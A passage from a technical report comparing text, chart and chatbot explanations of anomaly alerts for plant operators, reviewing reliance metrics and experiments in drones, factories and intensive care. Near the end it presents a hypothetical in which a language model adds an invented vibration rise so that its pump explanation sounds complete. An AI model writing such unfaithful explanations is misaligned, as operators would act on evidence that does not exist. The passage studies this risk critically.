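After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had been critical. The planner's group had detected more problems, but their answers were no more accurate overall. One member of that group wrote of the alerts that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues can't tell whether people forgot what they had understood or never formed a full picture. Either way, a good response to an alert is poor evidence that the operator could explain the event an hour later.

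A drone supervisor may not need to. A plant operator usually does, because the shift ends and someone else takes over the pump. For the operator at three in the morning, this may be enough:

> Cooling-water pump: flow low, motor current high. Read the outlet pressure.

The day shift needs to know what happened, what the night operator did about it and what is still open:

> At 03:00 the cooling-water pump's flow was 190 m³/h (expected 206) and its motor current was 54 A (expected 51.6). Of the last 40 similar alerts, 12 were real faults. The operator read the outlet pressure at 03:04 and started the standby pump at 03:10. Nobody has inspected the impeller yet.

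An alert that relies on what one person knows makes a bad record. "Low flow again" is clear to an operator who dealt with the same pump yesterday, but nearly useless to a colleague who was on leave or an engineer investigating a failure six months later. Software that shortens alerts for the screen should therefore store both the full version and the exact words the operator saw. Otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the operator ignored a clear alert or misunderstood a vague one.

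## What "acceptance" means and how it is measured

When a supplier reports that operators accept its alerts, it could mean that they like the system, agree with the alerts or act on them. Operators often do some of these without the others. The operator of the cooling-water pump may find the written explanation helpful and agree that something is stuck in the impeller, yet leave the pump running because the standby is dismantled in the workshop. Another operator may think the alert is false but start the standby anyway because the site's rules require it. The first operator would count as accepting the alert in a survey but not in the event log, and the reverse would be true of the second.

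### Attitude

Much questionnaire research on acceptance derives from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. People rate how strongly they believe a system would improve their performance at work and be easy to use. According to the model, these beliefs shape their intention to use the system, which in turn shapes how much they use it. Davis tested the model on office software, which people could often choose not to use. Control-room operators can't choose whether an alert appears, so the model is better suited to optional features, such as an explanation they can open for a score.

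The Van der Laan scale, from 1997, was originally designed to assess driving aids. People rate a system on nine pairs of opposite words, such as "useful" and "useless" or "nice" and "annoying", using a five-point scale from −2 to +2. The average of five pairs gives a usefulness score, and the average of the other four gives a satisfaction score. Separate scores make sense for alarms, because a loud alarm can be both very useful and very annoying.

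Trust questionnaires measure whether people think they can depend on the system. In a common one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive". In the formaldehyde-plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the AI's suggested decisions. A high trust rating is not good in itself. If only one alert in 320 is real, an operator who trusts every alert has misunderstood the detector.

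Many experiments also use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. It measures workload, not acceptance, but it can show whether reading an explanation takes too much effort. A low score is ambiguous because the explanation may have made the diagnosis easier, or the operator may have stopped checking it.

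### Action

Suppose the pump alert appears at 03:00. The operator clicks "acknowledge" at 03:01, reads the outlet pressure at 03:04 and starts the standby pump at 03:10. The acknowledgement time is one minute, but the operator took four minutes to start investigating and ten to change anything in the plant. If a study reports only "response time", the figure could be any of these three.

The response rate is the share of alerts that operators follow up, and the dismissal rate is the share they close without doing anything. Because most anomaly alerts have no defined response, researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as following one up, which might include opening a pump's trend chart. Researchers can't judge either rate without knowing which alerts were real, since dismissing a false alert is correct.

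Diagnosis accuracy is the share of alerts for which the operator names the right cause. It is the measure closest to the purpose of a written explanation, but also the hardest to get from a log, so researchers usually have to ask operators. Amazu and colleagues asked operators questions during the task, such as why they thought the low-pressure alarm was active, and scored the answers from 1 to 5.

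These measures all concern what people do after an alert. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which is not acting, or not taking precautions, when no alert comes. An operator who checks the pump after an alert is complying, while one who skips the hourly look at the pump's display because the detector is quiet is relying on the detector. Compliance should depend mainly on the detector's precision, and reliance on how many faults it misses.

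Alert logs contain no direct evidence of reliance in this sense. To measure it, a plant would have to record what operators check when no alert is active. A written explanation that makes the detector seem knowledgeable might also lead operators to look at the pump less often between alerts. In research on AI advice, "reliance" usually means following the advice, which is closer to what Meyer calls compliance.

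### Measuring action in a simulated plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed the simulator logs of 87 of the 92 volunteers at the formaldehyde plant. One group had plain white alarms and paper procedures. A second had alarms coloured by priority, a third also had the procedures on screen, and a fourth also had an AI assistant. The assistant detected faults early, described their possible consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

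Each participant worked through three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during a flood of alarms, and the operator had to hold the temperature down for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to fix the fault.

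For the valve scenario, the researchers used the log to calculate three times, all measured from the start of the fault. Reaction time ended when the operator switched the valve from automatic to manual, response time when the operator last adjusted it, and recovery time when the low-pressure alarm cleared. Because response time ran until the last adjustment, an operator who set the valve nearly right at once and fine-tuned it later had a long response time.

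In the two easier scenarios, the group with the AI assistant reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures, but its rate of errors (failing to restore the pressure or letting the plant shut down) was not significantly different. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference between these two groups was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. If the researchers had measured only acknowledged alarms, the assistant would have seemed to improve how people handled the flood of alarms.

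It isn't clear what a high number of acknowledgements means. The paper suggests in one place that acknowledging many alarms can show a poor grasp of which one is critical, but elsewhere treats more acknowledgements as better alarm management. The count also depends on how many alarms there were. In the valve scenario, the AI group acknowledged fewer alarms than the on-screen group, but it also had fewer to acknowledge. The share of alarms acknowledged would be easier to interpret than the count.

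Amazu and colleagues then used two statistical models to test which measures could predict an error. Reaction time did not help in either model. The number of alarms was among the best predictors in both, but this is partly circular, because an operator who is losing control of the plant sets off more alarms.

The models also estimated each group's chance of success:

| Scenario and model | Plain alarms | Priority colours | On-screen procedures added | AI added |
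|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor cooling, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Reactor cooling, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The models rank the groups differently in the reactor scenario, where help matters most. The Bayesian network ranks the group with priority colours and paper procedures well above the other groups, while logistic regression ranks the AI group first. The logistic model numbered the groups from 1 to 4 and used a single coefficient for that number, which pushes its estimates towards a steady improvement from each group to the next. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence for the AI assistant. But the network's estimates are based on only about 21 people per group, and everyone did the reactor scenario last, when they may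 have been tired.

The same experiment shows that ratings can reveal little about performance. Participants with priority colours rated the help they got in telling priorities apart above 4 on average in every scenario, while those with plain alarms rated it below 3. This difference was about as large in the easy scenarios as in the hard one, but the colours significantly reduced errors only in the hard one, so the ratings showed that participants noticed the colours but not how much the colours helped them.

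### Twenty alerts

Suppose a test presents 20 anomaly alerts, 14 of which indicate real faults. Few plants could expect such high precision, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

Operators A and B each review the same 20 alerts, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong. Operator A accepts all 20, so A's acceptance is 100% and A's accuracy is 14 / 20 = 70%. Operator B accepts 13 of the right alerts and 2 of the wrong ones, so B's acceptance is 15 / 20 = 75%. B also correctly rejects the other 4 wrong alerts, so B's accuracy is (13 + 4) / 20 = 85%.

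Acceptance alone can't rank two alert formats. If A had seen one format and B another, A's format would have had higher acceptance but lower accuracy. Accuracy can also differ widely when acceptance is equal. A person who accepts 15 of these alerts could make as few as 9 correct decisions, by accepting all 6 wrong alerts, or as many as 19, by accepting only one of them.

Accuracy is a better measure, but it treats all mistakes as equal. A makes 6 needless checks and misses no faults, while B makes 2 needless checks and misses one fault. B does better only if one missed fault is less harmful than four needless checks. For a pump whose failure could stop the cooling, A's habit of checking everything may well be safer, as long as there are few enough alerts to check them all. A study for a safety-critical plant should therefore report needless checks and missed faults separately.

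### Whether the advice changed anything

A single decision also can't show whether the operator followed the advice or would have decided the same way without it. *Why not both?* (2023), a study of how people use AI predictions, reports that when participants and the AI agreed, participants rated their reliance on it below 3 out of 7 in 29% of cases, so in those cases they were mostly following their own judgement.

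Researchers therefore often ask for a judgement before the advice appears and another afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice / all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice / decisions that differed from the advice at first

For numerical estimates, there is the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer towards the advice:

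weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an operator thinks the pump can run for another 20 hours, the software estimates 10, and the operator settles on 14. The weight of advice is (14 − 20) / (10 − 20) = 0.6. A value of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the operator adopted it completely. The formula doesn't work if the operator's first estimate already equals the advice.

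None of these three measures depends on whether the advice was right. If the pump could really have run for 25 hours, a weight of 0.6 made the operator's estimate worse. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong first judgements corrected after right advice / all wrong first judgements followed by right advice

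RSR = right first judgements kept after wrong advice / all right first judgements followed by wrong advice

To calculate them for the 20 alerts, the test has to record what A and B judge from the plant data before they see the alerts. Suppose each recognises 9 of the 14 real faults and wrongly suspects a fault in 1 of the 6 cases without one. After seeing the alerts, A switches to "fault" every time. B corrects 4 of the 5 missed faults, keeps the one wrong suspicion, and switches to "fault" in 1 of the 5 fault-free cases B had judged correctly. B therefore accepts 13 right alerts and 2 wrong ones.

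Operator C ends with the same decisions as B but had made all of them before seeing any alert, and never switches.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| RAIR | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| RSR | 0% | 80% | 100% |

B and C have the same values in the first two rows, but the alerts raised B's accuracy from 70% to 85% and left C's unchanged. Anyone who recorded only final decisions would mistake C's own skill for an effect of the explanations.

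*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two ratios into one number by dividing the rate at which people switch to right advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. This gives 80% / 20% = 4 for B and 100% / 100% = 1 for A, where 1 means that the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. The single number is convenient, but it doesn't show how much of the right advice a person follows. Someone who followed only 8% of the right advice and 2% of the wrong advice would also score 4, but would miss nearly all the faults that the alerts could have revealed.

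RAIR and RSR use only the cases where the person and the system disagreed at first, so B's ratios are each based on five alerts and C's RAIR on one. One different decision would move B's RAIR by 20 percentage points. Experiments therefore need far more than 20 alerts per format, usually spread over many people.

Schemmer and colleagues excluded cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the AI from the start relied on it or on their own judgement. They also count it as collaboration, not reliance, when a person and an AI both start out wrong and the person ends up right. In a plant, an operator who at first agrees with the detector's fault alert may read in the explanation that the crew is testing the pump at low speed, and realise that the alert is false. The explanation has clearly succeeded, but neither ratio counts this case.

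Asking operators for a first judgement also changes their task. On a real shift, the operator usually looks at the pump because of the alert, and someone who has already committed to an answer may read the explanation more critically. Researchers can instead give alerts to only one of two groups and compare the groups' average decisions. This can't show which operators changed their minds, but it is closer to their actual work.

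Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Sixteen reported accuracy, ten reported RAIR, nine reported RSR, eight reported the agreement fraction and eight reported the switch fraction. Because the studies have so few measures in common, it is often impossible to compare one study's explanations with another's.

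### Doctors who rated one thing and did another

Questionnaires are much cheaper than behavioural tests, but they may not be an adequate substitute. The clearest warning comes from medicine. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

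Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. In some cases the doctor saw only the patient's data. In others the doctor also saw the doses that other doctors had given, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The AI had assigned each patient to a group of similar patients, and the explanation listed the five measurements that best matched that group, so it was closer to the feature attributions on a plant dashboard than to a written diagnosis.

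The AI's suggestion shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour compared with the patient data alone. Adding an explanation did not measurably increase the advice's influence, as the shift was then 85 millilitres an hour. Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Their general attitude to AI, measured by four questions before the test, was hardly a better predictor. For fluid, the correlation between attitude and distance from the AI's dose was −0.078, which accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in that distance.

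For these correlations, the study counted a doctor as following the AI if the chosen dose was close to the suggested one, but some doctors would have chosen that dose anyway. Using the switch fraction would have revealed this problem, which makes the measure of behaviour less accurate and any real link with the ratings harder to find. There was also no agreed correct dose, so the study can't show whether the doctors who followed the AI did better. Even so, the doctors were experts doing a familiar task, and a supplier who had only their ratings could not have told which of them the advice had influenced.

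*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, found that people who said in a questionnaire that they relied more on an AI also followed its recommendations more often, with a correlation of 0.425. This accounts for only 18% of the variation in behaviour, though that is far more than among the doctors. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since saying that one relies on an AI is closer to following its advice than rating how useful its explanations were.

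That study also found that people who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions reported relying less on the AI. If the same is true of operators, an alert that gets them to check the outlet pressure could lower their reliance ratings while improving their decisions.

Ratings can also result from performance. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers to their error prediction, participants' ratings of their own awareness of the situation became the strongest predictor. But participants gave these ratings after each scenario, when many of them presumably knew whether they had lost control of the reactor, so a plant couldn't use such ratings as an early warning.

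### Weak points in acceptance experiments

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used members of the public or people recruited through online task platforms. In the formaldehyde plant study, the operators were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. Written explanations may well help students more than experienced operators, who already know what low flow with high current suggests. But experienced operators are also better able to notice a wrong explanation, so studies of students could overstate over-reliance.

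Many tests of alerts include no wrong ones. If all 20 alerts in the example had been right, A's habit of accepting everything would have earned a perfect score, and RSR would have been impossible to calculate. Each of the formaldehyde plant's three scenarios contained a real fault, so the experiment can't show whether the AI assistant would have led people to act on a false alert. Including wrong alerts may matter more when testing written explanations than when testing bare scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

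People also tend to respond to alerts less often when fewer of them are true. A test in which 14 of 20 alerts are true therefore poorly predicts response rates in a plant where one in 320 is true, but few researchers could keep participants long enough to test the realistic proportion.

Some experiments compare a written explanation with nothing, or with an older system, and have no group that sees the same facts as numbers. The AI group at the formaldehyde plant received earlier warnings, likely consequences and shorter instructions, so any of these could have caused its faster recovery. A fair control group would see the same facts in a chart or list.

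Novelty can distort results in either direction. People may read a new kind of alert carefully at first and skim it by the two-hundredth, or distrust it at first and come to depend on it later. Each scenario at the formaldehyde plant lasted under 20 minutes, and the doctors' whole session took about 45. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies follow how reliance develops over time. A plant could check for such changes by comparing its operators' responses in the first month with those in the sixth.

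## Text against numbers: what the experiments found

No known trial has compared written and numeric versions of the same anomaly alerts with working plant operators. The closest control-room experiment, by Amazu and colleagues at the simulated formaldehyde plant, can't isolate the effect of the AI assistant's text. The evidence on text comes from drone security, factory management, intensive care and a weather game. Most of these experiments compared text with charts, and only a few included a group that saw a result without an explanation, like the cooling-water pump's 0.87.

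### Drone alerts with a dashboard or a chatbot

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested explanations of alerts about cyberattacks on drones. An intrusion detector had classified data from the drones' wireless traffic and movements. The 57 participants, who all had some experience with AI or machine learning, reviewed 20 of its verdicts after the event and decided whether each was right. The researchers had picked 14 correct verdicts and 6 wrong ones, including some wrong verdicts with high confidence and some correct ones with low confidence, so participants couldn't just follow the detector whenever its confidence was high.

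A third of the participants saw only the verdict. Another third had a dashboard with four tools, which showed SHAP contributions for the alert, charted how each measurement generally affects the detector, found the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict, and let participants try other values. The rest typed questions to a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, an older language model from Meta, which ran the same tools and put the results into sentences. Since the dashboard and chatbot groups could get the same evidence, this experiment comes closer than most to testing format alone.

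| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected after right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first judgements kept after wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |

A participant who accepted all 20 verdicts without looking at them would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored barely higher than that, and the group without explanations scored lower.

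If each decision was a simple yes or no, the agreement and accuracy figures also reveal how many verdicts of each kind the average participant accepted:

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 14 | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Without an explanation, people accepted 76% of the right verdicts and 70% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell them apart. Both kinds of explanation led people to accept more of the right verdicts, but neither helped them reject the wrong ones.

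This experiment is weak evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' concern that fluent chatbot answers make people accept advice without checking it, though the concern may well be right. They report only whether the three groups differed at all, with no direct test of the chatbot against the dashboard. With 19 people in each group and the published spreads, a gap as wide as the one between 29% and 11% would turn up about one time in seven even if the two formats had the same effect. The gaps in agreement and accuracy are even weaker evidence. The published test statistics for the reliance measures also look too large for 57 people, perhaps because the analysis counted each person more than once. Each participant faced only six wrong verdicts, so each person's RSR is based on very few decisions.

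Participants rated the chatbot slightly higher than the dashboard on the usefulness of its explanations (4.10 against 3.90), their understanding of the detector (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). A supplier who saw only these ratings and the agreement figures would have chosen the chatbot, although its users were, if anything, less accurate than the dashboard's.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes a larger experiment, in which 306 people decided whether to approve loans. It reports clear over-reliance, and only limited gains in understanding and trust from a chatbot compared with a dashboard. Loan decisions are very different from pump alerts, but the result makes it less likely that the drone study's findings were a fluke of one small sample.

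### Simple questions and hard ones

Two experiments used factory data. The first, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), had 20 participants, 18 of them with a background in computer science. Each solved four problems about a simulated factory, two with a commercial dashboard and two with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Two problems only required looking something up. The other two required weighing several figures, for instance to decide which cutting machine would save the most money if it switched itself off when idle. For each problem, ten people used the dashboard and the other ten used the chatbot.

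| Problem | Time with the chatbot, compared with the dashboard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Day with the highest energy use | 41% less | Same |
| Idle time of one machine in one week | 8% more (could be chance) | No clear difference |
| Best machine for automatic switch-off | 46% less | Higher with the chatbot |
| Best machines for an urgent order | 30% more (could be chance) | No clear difference |

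Participants reported less mental workload with the chatbot on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first. No single result in the table is strong evidence, because the study made many comparisons with only ten people in each group.

Participants' preferences were more clear-cut. When speed mattered, 15 of the 20 would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. When they needed high confidence in the information, 18 would choose the dashboard and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. Several said this was because the dashboard let them see the underlying values. Some who doubted the chatbot repeated their question to see whether the answer changed, which used up part of the time it had saved them. One author has a senior post at Zerynth, which supplied the dashboard, and the researchers built the chatbot themselves, so they had some stake in both.

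The second experiment was much larger, and its participants were closer to the people who make such decisions. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, recruited 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries through an online platform and gave each either a chatbot or a dashboard. Both tools drew on the same year of simulated machine data, including alarms and maintenance records. The managers then completed three tasks of increasing difficulty.

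| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

In the easy task, finding the day with the lowest energy consumption, the chatbot saved users more than half a minute. In the harder tasks, chatbot users were slower on average, but the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot's lead in accuracy shrank significantly between the easy and the hard task. Its users reported less workload in all tasks, but that advantage also fell by more than half.

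The researchers' explanation is that a dashboard keeps all the figures in view, while someone using a chatbot has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. They draw on Iris Vessey's 1991 theory of cognitive fit, which holds that people solve a problem best when the display suits the kind of thinking the problem requires. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris, in which people who searched for data by text made better simple decisions and people who used a visual tool made better complex ones.

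At least two other things could explain the result. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard group had learned to use the dashboard by the time it reached the hard task. The chatbot also ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, and the model itself may have produced some of the wrong answers. A newer model might do better at the hard task, but its users would still need a way to check the answer.

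For the cooling-water pump, "What was the flow at 03:00?" is an easy question of this kind. Deciding whether the cause is debris, the flow meter or the current meter is more like the hard task, because the operator has to compare several readings at once. A chart or short table should therefore stay on the screen next to any text.

The lower workload didn't make managers more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone, but they said they would be more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard after verifying the information with another analytical tool. The managers who rated their own data skills lowest were 12 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than with the dashboard, but the planned test of whether data skills changed the effect of the format was not significant. This result therefore needs a further experiment.

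In all of these studies, the chatbot responded only when asked a question, whereas a written alert appears by itself. This difference matters in a control room because an operator who has just seen "anomaly score 0.87" doesn't yet know what to ask. One participant in the smaller factory study found dashboards more useful for people in that position.

### Graphs and written summaries in intensive care

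Work in a neonatal intensive care unit, which treats sick newborn babies, resembles control-room work more closely than the factory tasks do. Monitors continuously record heart rate, oxygen, temperature and blood pressure. Probes fall off and produce false readings, and experienced staff have to decide what to do, if anything.

In an experiment published in 2005, 40 doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care viewed real patients' data in segments covering about 40 minutes each. Half of the cases appeared as trend graphs and half as text written by two experts, who described the data without interpreting them medically. Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they had the text, and they were no slower. Yet most said they preferred the graphs.

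No hospital can have experts write a summary for every baby every hour, so researchers next tested whether software could do it. In *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008) repeated the experiment, adding text from a program called BT-45 as a third format. The program's developers included members of the Aberdeen group behind SumTime-Turbine.

The 35 participants included all the junior and senior doctors on the unit. Each worked through 24 cases, eight in each format, and had up to three minutes to choose from a list of 18 actions. The researchers didn't tell them that a computer had written some of the texts. Every case received a score:

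score = appropriate actions chosen / all appropriate actions − inappropriate actions chosen / all inappropriate actions

Somebody who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35.

| | Graphs | Text by experts | Text by computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Time to first appropriate action | 73 s | 77 s | 79 s |

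Text written by experts did better than both computer-generated text and graphs. The gain of 0.06 was real but small, about the same as finding the second of two appropriate actions in one case out of eight. The computer-generated text did about as well as the graphs, and the differences in time could be due to chance.

The experts' text had two advantages unrelated to its format. Its writers left out obvious false readings, such as a sudden drop to zero when a probe came off, while people with the graphs had to spot these themselves. The same three experts had also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They avoided medical interpretation in the text, and a computer scientist checked it for any, but they may still have emphasised the changes they considered important. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from their selection of facts. The computer's text did not beat the graphs,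 which also suggests that sentences alone were not enough.

This result may understate the value of the computer-written texts, because staff used graphs like these every day, had no such experience with the program's texts, and might have improved with practice. But a study of 35 people could easily miss a modest difference in either direction. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, a review of 20 studies, likewise reports that computer-written summaries did not improve decisions compared with charts of data over time, but cites only two studies for this.

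van der Meulen and colleagues mention an analysis of how the two kinds of text differed. The experts wrote longer texts that told a more coherent story and more often grouped related measurements. Several participants found the computer's descriptions "awkward" or "inconsistent". Current language models would have little trouble with the style. Grouping the measurements is harder, because the writer has to know which ones belong together. For the pump, this means putting low flow and high motor current in the same sentence, as an engineer would.

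In the 2005 experiment, the neonatal staff preferred the format with which they made worse decisions, so preferences stated in interviews may be a poor guide to display design. The same caution applies to Boxberg, where all five operators gave the chart of signal contributions the top mark.

The best format may also differ from person to person. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2014), one of the few studies to test tables of numbers as well as text and graphs, gave nurses suggestions for adjusting a patient's care plan in each format. Both the format and the nurses' ability to read graphs affected how efficiently they made decisions. A plant can't easily give each crew member a different screen, but it could show each alert as both text and a chart so that operators can use whichever they read faster.

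### Adding text to a SHAP chart

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes an experiment on much the same change that the Boxberg developers made when they added a paragraph to their charts. Clinicians received an AI's advice as the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. Acceptance, measured by weight of advice, was highest with the written interpretation.

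Ratings rose in the same order. The three forms scored 60, 69 and 73 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Clinicians rated their confidence in using the system at an average of 2.7, 3.3 and 3.5 out of 5. In both cases, the SHAP chart accounted for most of the improvement and the text for the rest.

The clinicians moved further towards the AI's advice when they could read an interpretation of it, which is an improvement only if the AI is usually right. The text also included medical knowledge that the chart lacked, so the larger shift may have come from the added facts rather than the written format.

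Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance in this experiment, but the study of intensive-care doctors choosing doses for sepsis patients found no such link between ratings and behaviour. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) reports an attempt to separate the effects of content and format in a study of members of the public and medical students. It compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which measures how the result changes when one input is missing. Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more. But when the researchers took format into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 in text and SHAP in a chart. The apparent preference for one method was therefore probably a preference for text.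 These findings are based on participants' opinions of the explanations, and the neonatal experiment shows that such opinions can be misleading.

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a model's recommendation did not increase health professionals' satisfaction with the model, their trust in it or their understanding of it. Most had already responded positively to the recommendation alone, which left less room for improvement. Those with less expertise found the model more helpful, even without an explanation.

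### Text with graphics in a weather game

van der Meulen and colleagues suggested showing computer-written text next to the graphs, but they did not test the combination. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*, did so in an online game with 442 adults whom they recruited through social media. Players used forecasts of rain and temperature to decide where to send an ice-cream seller, and stated how confident they were. They won more if they were confident and right, and lost money if they were confident and wrong.

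| | Graphs only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average winnings, all players | 81 | 101 | 118 |
| Average confidence, all players | 79% | 66% | 84% |
| Average winnings, women | 61 | 114 | 118 |

Players with both text and graphs won about 45% more than those with graphs only. They also won more than players with text only, but that difference could be due to chance. Keeping the graphs most clearly helped players' confidence. Players with only text won more than players with only graphs but felt less sure of their choices.

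Nearly all of the gain came from women, as men won similar amounts with every format. Gkatzia and colleagues relate this to research on verbal and spatial tasks. But differences between subgroups often disappear in repeat experiments, and one game is not enough evidence for choosing a control-room display by the operator's sex.

The researchers tested two styles of text. One used the fixed phrases of the World Meteorological Organization, so that a 30% chance of rain became "possible - less likely than not". The other imitated television forecasters and described the same day as "Mainly dry with sunny spells", leaving out the rain. Players did about equally well with both, but that finding probably doesn't apply to pump alerts. In the game, a wrong guess cost some imaginary money either way, so it made sense to act on the most likely outcome. If a pump alert left out a 30% chance of failure,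 the plant could lose its cooling.

Gkatzia and colleagues argue that numbers alone don't work for many people. They cite a study in Germany and the United States in which about 30% of participants couldn't say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the greatest risk. Plant operators work with numbers all day and would presumably do much better, so text may help them less than it helped the players.

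### What transfers to a control room

People's opinion of a format is a poor guide to how well they decide with it, and this is the finding that transfers best to control rooms. It appeared among intensive-care staff who were experts at their task and used real patient data, and nothing about a control room seems likely to change it. Well-chosen facts should also help plant operators, since false readings and related measurements are as common in plants as in hospitals.

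The response rates, however, can't be carried over to a real plant. If operators at the plant with 288 false alerts and one real fault a day accepted false alerts as often as the drone study's participants accepted wrong verdicts, those with a dashboard would act on 70%, or about 202 a day, and those with a chatbot on 80%, or about 230. At ten minutes per alert, the chatbot would add nearly five hours of needless work a day. Real operators would soon stop acting on so many. But a format that makes wrong alerts convincing can do much more harm in a plant with rare faults than an experiment with 6 wrong verdicts in 20 would suggest.

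Participants in these experiments were not interrupted the way operators in a control room are. The neonatal staff sat in a quiet room with one case at a time, and the participants in the drone study reviewed events that were already over. Under these conditions, text did not measurably slow the neonatal staff. When other alarms are sounding, an operator may stop reading after the first few words, and may not ask a chatbot anything if it needs three questions before it gives a useful answer.

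Unlike the participants in these experiments, operators can also check the plant. The neonatal staff couldn't examine the baby, and the participants in the drone study had only recorded data. An operator who doubts the pump alert can read the outlet pressure or send somebody to listen to the motor. Such checks could make a wrong explanation less harmful than the experiments imply, provided the text leads the operator to make them and isn't so convincing that the operator skips them.

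A trial with plant operators would be hard to run but possible. Detecting a difference in accuracy as small as the three percentage points between the drone study's dashboard and chatbot would require about 190 people in each group, while a large power unit like Boxberg's has four or five operators on shift. It would be better to have every operator use every format, as in the neonatal experiment, so that differences between people matter less. A plant could take 24 past events from its archive, including some false alerts, and show each operator eight as numbers, eight as charts and eight as text. All three versions would have to contain the same facts, including any suspected cause. The neonatal researchers needed three sessions per person, all within ten days, and arranged cover on the ward when necessary.

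## Explanations that sound right and are wrong

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, faithful if it correctly reports the evidence and the detector's decision, and true if its statements about the plant are right. An operator who reads only the text can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but has to check the data or the plant to find out whether it is faithful or true.

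### Plausible, faithful and true

Many people would accept this explanation of the cooling-water pump's alert:

> Vibration has been rising since midnight, which points to a worn bearing. The pump is running poorly, so flow is low and the motor is drawing more current.

The pump's vibration was exactly at the value the detector expected, so the explanation is unfaithful in reporting a rise. The language model added the rise to complete the account, which is plausible and reads like something an engineer might write.

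Now suppose that the crew runs the healthy pump at a reduced speed for a test, and that the detector's training data included no such period. The detector raises an alert, and a template prints:

> The cooling-water pump's readings do not match normal operation. The anomaly score is 0.87, above the threshold of 0.80.

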